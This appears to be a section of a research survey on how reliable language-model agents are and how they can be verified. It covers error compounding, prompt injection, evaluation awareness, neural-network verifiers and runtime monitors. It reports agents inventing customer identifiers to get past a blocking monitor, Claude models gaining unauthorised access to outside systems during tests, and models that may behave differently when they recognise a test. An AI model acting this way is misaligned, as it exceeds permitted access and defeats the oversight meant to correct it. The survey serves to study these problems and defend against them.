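Small error rates matter more for agents than for models that answer single questions, because an agent's task may take hundreds of steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. To complete 99% of 100-step tasks without a mistake, it would need to get 99.99% of its steps right.

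This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but agents can correct many of their mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. If a check catches a share *c* of the mistakes and the agent puts those right, the error rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*):

| Share of mistakes caught and corrected | Errors left per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
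|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 37% |
| Half | 1 in 200 | 61% |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

A good check can therefore reduce errors as much as switching to a model that makes 100 times fewer mistakes. Claude had a proof checker for its work on software libraries, but few tasks have a check that good. The agent also can't correct a step it can't undo, such as submitting a form.

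The 37% also depends on the errors being independent. At the same average error rate, an agent whose errors cluster in a few tasks completes more tasks without a mistake. For example, an agent might misunderstand one task in 20 and get a fifth of the steps in those tasks wrong, but make no mistakes on the others. Its average error rate would still be 1% per step, but it would complete 95% of its tasks without a mistake.

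Clustered errors make some checks much weaker, however. If an agent tried every step three times and took the majority answer, independent errors would fall from one step in 100 to about three in 10,000, and the agent would complete 97% of its 100-step tasks. But if it makes the same mistake each time, voting doesn't help. In Kelly and colleagues' results, about half the shortfall on the 16-try measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

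Asking a second model helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to fail the same questions. In one family of four spatial-reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three caused few errors. Knight and Leveson's independently written programs had the same weakness. Rewording the question may work better, since a model's failures seldom carry over to similar questions. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because many of the similar questions differed in their correct answer as well as their wording.

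### Inputs that somebody chose

Verification of a Mars lander has to account for unexpected winds and wrong temperature readings, but it can assume that nobody controls the wind to make the lander crash and that a temperature reading can't contain an instruction. Neither assumption holds for a language-model agent, which receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text. A stranger can therefore write instructions into the page, and the agent may follow them. This is called prompt injection.

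Bensalem and colleagues cite success rates above 84% for attacks on agents in the benchmark Agent Security Bench. The benchmark is older than the current models, which may well resist more of its attacks. But attackers can keep inventing new attacks that a fixed benchmark doesn't include.

Attackers undermine the statistics behind random testing. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains wording that misleads an agent. If the agent visits pages at random, it will rarely encounter that wording, and thousands of clean test runs are good evidence that the wording is rare. But an attacker who discovers the wording can put it on every page the agent visits. The tests correctly measured how rare the wording was, but that measurement no longer predicts how often the agent will fail.

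Engineers can reduce the danger by limiting what an agent reads, or what it can do after reading something from a stranger. The second measure protects the user even if the model follows the stranger's instructions.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A testbed can differ from the real spacecraft by accident, as the Remote Agent's did. A language model can also respond to signs that it is being tested, so it might behave better during a test than in use.

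*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 cases of real use, and asked questions about where each record had come from. A model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen case of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

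The models read finished records and answered a direct question, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly. The models also responded partly to writing style, since they all rated records of real use as more realistic when a Claude model had produced them. In an earlier study from 2025, the best model was worse at this than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

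Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence for such changes is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, researchers edited a model's written reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being tested, which changed how often the model acted covertly. In another, Knecht and colleagues made similar edits in models with public weights and found at most small effects on their answers. Both results may be right, because thoughts about being tested could change how a model acts when it has something to hide without changing how it answers questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that recognising tests is not a single ability.

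Evaluators already treat models' awareness of being tested as a serious problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside organisation declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

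Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real surroundings as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. Such incidents seem rare, but most of those records showed no sign of internet access, so there was little opportunity for one to occur.

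*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after finding further unintended actions. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use. JPL faced less of a trade-off between safety and realism, because driving a full-sized rover around a test yard on Earth is fairly realistic and unlikely to harm outsiders.

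### Code that reveals little

In some respects, the program that runs a language model is as easy to analyse as Curiosity's code. It multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed sequence, so engineers can show that it will finish calculating each word. But this doesn't help them predict which word it will produce, because that depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

Researchers can read a little from those numbers by studying the activity inside a model as it works. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a simple classifier trained on this activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. It scored above 0.7 on the same scale as Li's models, which is well above guessing but far from proof. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to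 behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did in normal use. Engineers could use this method to make tests more realistic, but they would need access to the model's internals, which the companies behind the leading models don't give to outsiders.

A model's written reasoning is easier to read but not always a reliable guide to what the model does. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model, usually a small one, made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

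### The version that goes into use

The Deep Space 1 project refused to send a small patch after only one night of testing, but companies that use a language model over the internet may not control when it changes. For example, Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions, but before they began the main evaluation, Google withdrew the model and redirected its requests to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash.

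A successor model may be better on average and still fail at something the old model did correctly. A company that had tested its agent with the old model would have to repeat the tests to find such failures, just as NASA requires projects to verify reused software again.

The same model can also behave very differently when its settings change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 67.6% of the families correctly on all 16 tries with a high reasoning setting, but only 35.3% with a low one. A company that tests an agent on the high setting and then switches to the low one to save money is using an agent it hasn't tested.

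This assumption is easier to restore than most of the others. A company can run a model with public weights on its own computers and leave it unchanged, as a spacecraft operator would. But the websites and other tools the agent uses will still change. Bensalem and colleagues say that keeping guarantees valid under such changes is an unsolved problem.

### Narrow agents and general ones

An agent that handles airline bookings with five tools meets more of the assumptions. Its developers can list its commands, write down when it may issue a refund, keep it off the open web, and test the exact version they will use. Bensalem and colleagues cite Agent-C, a system that, in retail and airline tests, followed all its formal rules about the order of actions. This is good evidence that the approach can work for narrow agents, though only for the rules that were written down.

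Developers can also restrict an agent to tasks that its model does consistently. Claude Fable 5.1 passed the 16-try test on 81.5% of the reasoning and language families but only 30.5% of the vision families. Keeping it off vision tasks would make it more reliable without improving the model. But a customer could still type anything into the booking agent, and its developers still couldn't work out its behaviour from the code.

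The case for a general model is that a narrow program can't respond sensibly to a situation it can't represent. When HAKUTO-R crossed the crater rim, its software could only classify the altimeter's reading as a fault. A general model with the same readings and a map might have included a cliff among the possible explanations. Similarly, Perseverance's planner can drop or delay an activity but can't invent a new one. Both programs rely on the closed-world assumption.

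There is less evidence that general models respond well in such cases. In Anthropic's security incidents, the models could at least consider that the simulation might be real, which a closed planner could not, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. But Anthropic reports that when it edited one record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm and still went ahead. Kelly and colleagues also found that in about 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

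Evidence from space missions can't yet settle which type of system copes better with the unexpected, because no language model used on a mission has controlled a spacecraft.

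## What can be proved or enforced about a language-model agent today?

An agent consists of a neural network that produces text and ordinary software that turns the text into actions. Researchers try to prove properties of the network, its plans, and the surrounding software. Proofs about the network are the hardest, and so far they cover either small networks or small changes to one input. Checking plans and actions is much easier and works with a model of any size, but someone has to write the rules to check them against.

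### How a verifier handles a small network

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a range for each input and a claim about the output. It tries to prove that the claim holds for every input in those ranges, or to find an input that breaks it. Many of these networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or 0 if that sum is negative.

Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes *a* − *b*, another computes *b* − *a*, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network adds the two outputs, and a verifier must prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. It first calculates that each output lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because they don't account for the fact that the two outputs can't both be positive. The verifier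 then considers two cases. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is at most 1. The other case gives the same limit, so the claim holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

Every split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although good bounds usually make most splits unnecessary. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning they sometimes fail to prove a true claim.

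### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the main track had 3,373 claims about 467 networks. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 claims and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

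| What the networks do | Parameters | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a simulated drone stable | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify pictures (two small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classify pictures (100 categories) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
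| Classify pictures (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks, which recommend turns to an aircraft from five measurements, show how useful such proofs can be. A single proof can cover a whole range of flight situations. When researchers first verified these networks, checking some claims took days, and other checks never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 claims with a limit of 116 seconds per claim.

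The claims about image networks are much weaker. A typical one is that the network will give one particular photograph the same label if every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. A proof of this applies only to that photograph. Some of the VGG16 claims concern a change to a single pixel, which helps explain how α,β-CROWN could prove all 18 for such a large network.

Transformers matter most here because language models are transformers. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and label about 60% of small pictures correctly. The benchmark's designers removed the claims that simpler methods could settle, so 123 proofs out of 200 is a better result than it looks. Another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. ACT's result may be a real advance, but the benchmark contains few if any false claims that would expose a faulty proof, and ACT gave ten wrong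 answers on other benchmarks.

Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck gave none and came second, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding agent. When Claude proved properties of software libraries, a separate proof checker examined every proof. The competition does not yet require verifiers to produce proofs that such a checker could examine, but Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

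### From small networks to language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends these methods to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The aim is to certify that GPT-2's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. Computing exact sensitivities for all 50,257 possible tokens would take too long, so the method computes them only for the 20 most likely.

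Such a certificate covers a tiny neighbourhood of one text. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all to prove a claim about every sequence. Verification becomes practical only if the inputs have a structure that a formula can describe, such as a fixed format.

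The sentence classifiers in the competition avoid this problem because the verifier checks only a small network, not the language model that feeds it. The language model converts each sentence into numbers, and the small network uses 30 of them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier's counterexamples are combinations of numbers that may not correspond to any real sentence.

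Even a larger and faster verifier would need a claim worth proving, written as a formula about the network's outputs. "The next token stays the same" is easy to write this way, but nobody knows how to do it for "the agent never deletes a file that a colleague still needs."

### One rule and five actions

Rules about actions are easier to state. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how to make agents' plans safe. They divide the work into specification (writing a rule formally), verification (checking a plan against the rule), and enforcement (responding to a violation).

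One of their examples is a rule that an agent must authenticate before it reads data. In temporal logic, this is:

`G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access)`

Here `G` means "always", like `[]` in SPIN's notation, `¬` means "not" and `⇒` means "implies". At every step, if there is no valid authentication, the agent must not access data. Suppose a customer-service agent does the following:

| Step | Action | `auth` | `access` | Rule |
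|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the customer's name | false | false | holds |
| 2 | Confirms the customer's identity | true | false | holds |
| 3 | Reads the customer's orders | true | true | holds |
| 4 | Closes the session | false | false | holds |
| 5 | Reads the orders again | false | true | broken |

A checker only has to go through the rows one by one. If the agent submits its whole plan, the checker can reject it before the first step. But most agents choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one, so the checker has to run alongside the agent and can examine only the next action.

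Proving that an agent will never produce a bad plan is much harder, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with plan length. Dantas and colleagues report that existing systems of this type handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may take hundreds.

### Two formulas for the same sentence

"Authenticate before reading data" could also mean that authenticating once is enough. That rule has a different formula:

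`¬access W auth`

`W` means "until, if ever", so the agent must not access data until it has authenticated. All five steps obey this rule, because the agent authenticated at step 2 and first read data at step 3. Someone has to decide which rule the company wants. Neither formula specifies whose data the agent reads, so an agent could authenticate one customer and then read another's orders.

Language models often get such translations wrong. The review's scores come from Planetarium, a benchmark of planning problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 24.8% without extra training, and the best model with extra training scored 34.2%. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were grammatically valid, so about 71% were valid but had the wrong meaning. A plan checker would accept these translations and then check the plan against the wrong problem.

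GPT-4o is from 2024, and current models probably do better. People can also help. In a separate study of translation into temporal logic, the model got 44.4% of formulas right when it worked alone and 86.1% when it could resolve ambiguities with the user.

### Blocking an action with AgentSpec

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), is a small language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions, and a response. For the authentication rule, the trigger is an attempt to read customer data, the condition is that there is no valid authentication, and the response could be to stop the agent.

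AgentSpec intercepts each action the language model proposes before the agent's software carries it out. It looks for rules whose trigger matches the action and tests their conditions against the current situation. If a rule's conditions are true, AgentSpec carries out that rule's response, which can be to stop the agent, ask a person for approval, substitute a different action or make the model reconsider. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead.

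Each rule takes milliseconds to check. In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, and all hazardous actions by agents that control simulated robots. These results depend on having the right rules, and the rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robots identified only about 71% of the dangerous cases.

### Predicting trouble with Pro2Guard

AgentSpec checks the action the agent is about to take. Pro2Guard, which some of the same researchers developed and later renamed ProbGuard, estimates whether the agent is likely to reach an unsafe state.

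To use Pro2Guard, developers first record many runs of the agent and describe the state at each moment by a few facts, such as whether the stove is on. Pro2Guard counts how often each state follows another and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. It then calculates the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state from each state. While the agent is running, Pro2Guard looks up its current state and intervenes if that chance is above a threshold.

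Suppose a household robot has a pan on a hot stove. In the recorded runs (with invented numbers), it next turned the stove off 80% of the time and left the room 20% of the time. After it left, a fire started in 30% of cases, and in the other 70% it returned to the hot stove. If *p* is the chance of an eventual fire while the robot is at the stove, and *q* is the chance once it has left, then:

*p* = 0.2*q* and *q* = 0.3 + 0.7*p*

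The solution is *p* ≈ 7% and *q* ≈ 35%. With a threshold of 30%, Pro2Guard does not intervene while the robot is at the stove, but does when it walks out. With a threshold of 5%, it would intervene earlier, but 93% of those interventions would interrupt runs that would have ended without a fire.

In tests with household agents, Pro2Guard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms.

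Pro2Guard also has a statistical guarantee that its estimates are accurate if developers record enough runs. The guarantee applies only if later runs resemble the recorded ones, so it may fail when a supplier replaces the model or an attacker plants instructions on a web page. A Markov chain predicts the next state from the current state alone, so it may describe a language-model agent poorly, because the agent may act on something it read an hour ago. Developers can add such information to the state, but then they need many more recorded runs.

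### Monitors as automated live oversight

AgentSpec and Pro2Guard automate live oversight, so they provide no evidence beforehand of what the agent will try to do. Engineers can still verify the monitor itself before deployment, as in the Simplex design. A correct monitor enforces its rules no matter which model proposes the actions.

Checks made before a task starts cannot account for facts that become available only during it. Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care robot that must visit three rooms without disturbing anyone's rest. Software can check the schedule before the robot sets off, but only the robot's sensors can reveal that one room is closed for a medical procedure. The robot's speed and distance from people also need checking as it moves.

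Bensalem and colleagues conclude that safe agents need three separate layers of protection. Their argument for checking at three different times is convincing, but one program could do all the checks if it kept the stages separate internally. They also show how to combine the layers' guarantees. For example, if each layer fails at most 1% of the time, all three work at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are related. It is difficult to confirm the 1% figure because the steps of an agent's run are not independent samples. They list this as an open problem.

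### When blocking ruins the task

Even when a monitor stops most of an agent's unsafe actions, the agent may complete very few tasks correctly and safely. Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) call this *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two models with public weights, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer-service tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark. Their monitor blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely.

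The main reason was that the agents looked for ways around the monitor. When it blocked them for lack of authentication, they made up customer identifiers and tried again. If a monitor has an independent 94% chance of catching each unsafe action, and an agent makes ten unsafe attempts in one task, the chance that at least one gets through is 46%. Even if the monitor blocks all ten, the agent may never finish the task.

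Both models are small, so they might have failed many of these tasks even without a monitor. Results for Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions, suggest that enforcement doesn't have to reduce success. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) explains that Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to check them while the model is still writing its next action. If that action would break a rule, the model backs up and writes a different action.

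With Agent-C, GPT-5 followed the rules in 100% of cases, up from 83.7%, and the share of tasks it completed while following them rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%. In a separate comparison by Agent-C's developers, a different group of agents followed the rules in 82.3% of cases with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Offering the model another way forward seems to work much better than just refusing, although GPT-5 is also far more capable than the models in Sah's study. An agent can still obey every rule about the order of actions while using an invented identifier, unless another rule requires the software to check identifiers against real records.

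Dantas and colleagues judge most of this evidence weak. They adapted GRADE, a scale from medical research, to rate the evidence for the field's nine main claims. They gave seven the lowest rating, "very low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the translation scores, Pro2Guard's early warnings, the loss of task success and the 100% compliance, so the low ratings apply to encouraging and discouraging results alike. Each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

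The review has weaknesses too. One person selected the studies, and a later check found 11 relevant ones that the review had missed.

### Proofs that hold for any model

The software around the model is the easiest part to prove things about, especially now that language models can write many of the proofs. AgentVerify assumes the language model might return anything, and uses a model checker to test whether the surrounding software still follows its rules. The result doesn't depend on the language model's size, training or honesty.

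AgentProof does something similar for workflows, which are diagrams of the steps an agent may take and their permitted order. It can check a workflow of 5,000 steps in under a second. Its developers examined 18 workflows and found that about a quarter had structural defects and more than half broke a rule requiring human approval. These are ordinary design mistakes that developers can fix before anyone uses the agent. However, AgentProof needs a workflow defined in advance, and many agents decide their steps as they go.

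Such proofs establish only what the software enforces. If the software requires approval for every payment, a proof can show that no payment is made without approval, but not that the agent will propose sensible payments or that the person approving them will read the details.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set a more ambitious goal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of powerful systems to provide a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of failure:

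Pr(*M* violates *φ* in *E*) ≤ *ε*

*M* is the AI system, *E* the world model, *φ* the specification and *ε* the largest acceptable risk. This is the kind of statement a model checker establishes, with a probability added. Developers could also apply it to single outputs. For example, if an AI system proposed a plan for running a power grid, the operators would use the plan only if it came with a valid proof.

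The verification competition includes small examples of this. In one benchmark, each network combines a controller, a model of the physical system it controls, and a certificate that is supposed to show that the system stays within safe limits. The systems have two to six variables. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving six certificates correct and six wrong. The drone benchmark is similar, but its model of the drone is itself a small neural network trained to imitate a drone's physics. The 68 proofs therefore apply only to this model, and a real drone may behave differently.

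### Can anyone write down enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to symbols, and tells us about the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. To prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything harmful, for instance, researchers would need a model of what every possible sequence does in a human body, as well as detailed measurements of the starting conditions. The specification raises a similar problem, because "harm" has no agreed mathematical definition.

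Defenders of the proposal reply that a world model can be useful without being complete. It can allow for a range of possible behaviours where the real one is uncertain. Developers can start with limited systems, such as a power grid or a factory, and specify a few outcomes to avoid instead of defining harm in general. A monitor can also compare the real world with the model and switch to a simple backup controller if the two no longer match.

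These replies work well for limited systems but are less convincing for an agent with open access to the internet. A model of the agent's environment that covered everything strangers might do would include so many possibilities that hardly any useful action could be proved safe. Similarly, no touchdown software could be proved correct if every sensor might give a false signal at any moment. The backup controller also needs a safe state to return to. An agent can usually stop, but stopping doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

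Dickson also doubted that AI would make formal verification much easier in time to help. Claude's proofs about software libraries have weakened that objection for code. Dickson's main objection remains, because the human body, unlike a program, has no exact definition.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million towards the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. For language-model agents, the closest existing system may be Google's VeriGuard. It has a language model write a policy as a program, proves before use that the program follows stated rules, and then uses that program to check the agent's actions. Bensalem and colleagues report that this reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. VeriGuard thus has a specification and a verifier, but its guarantee covers only whether actions follow the policy, not their effects in the world.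 Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives a formal guarantee for an agent's whole task.
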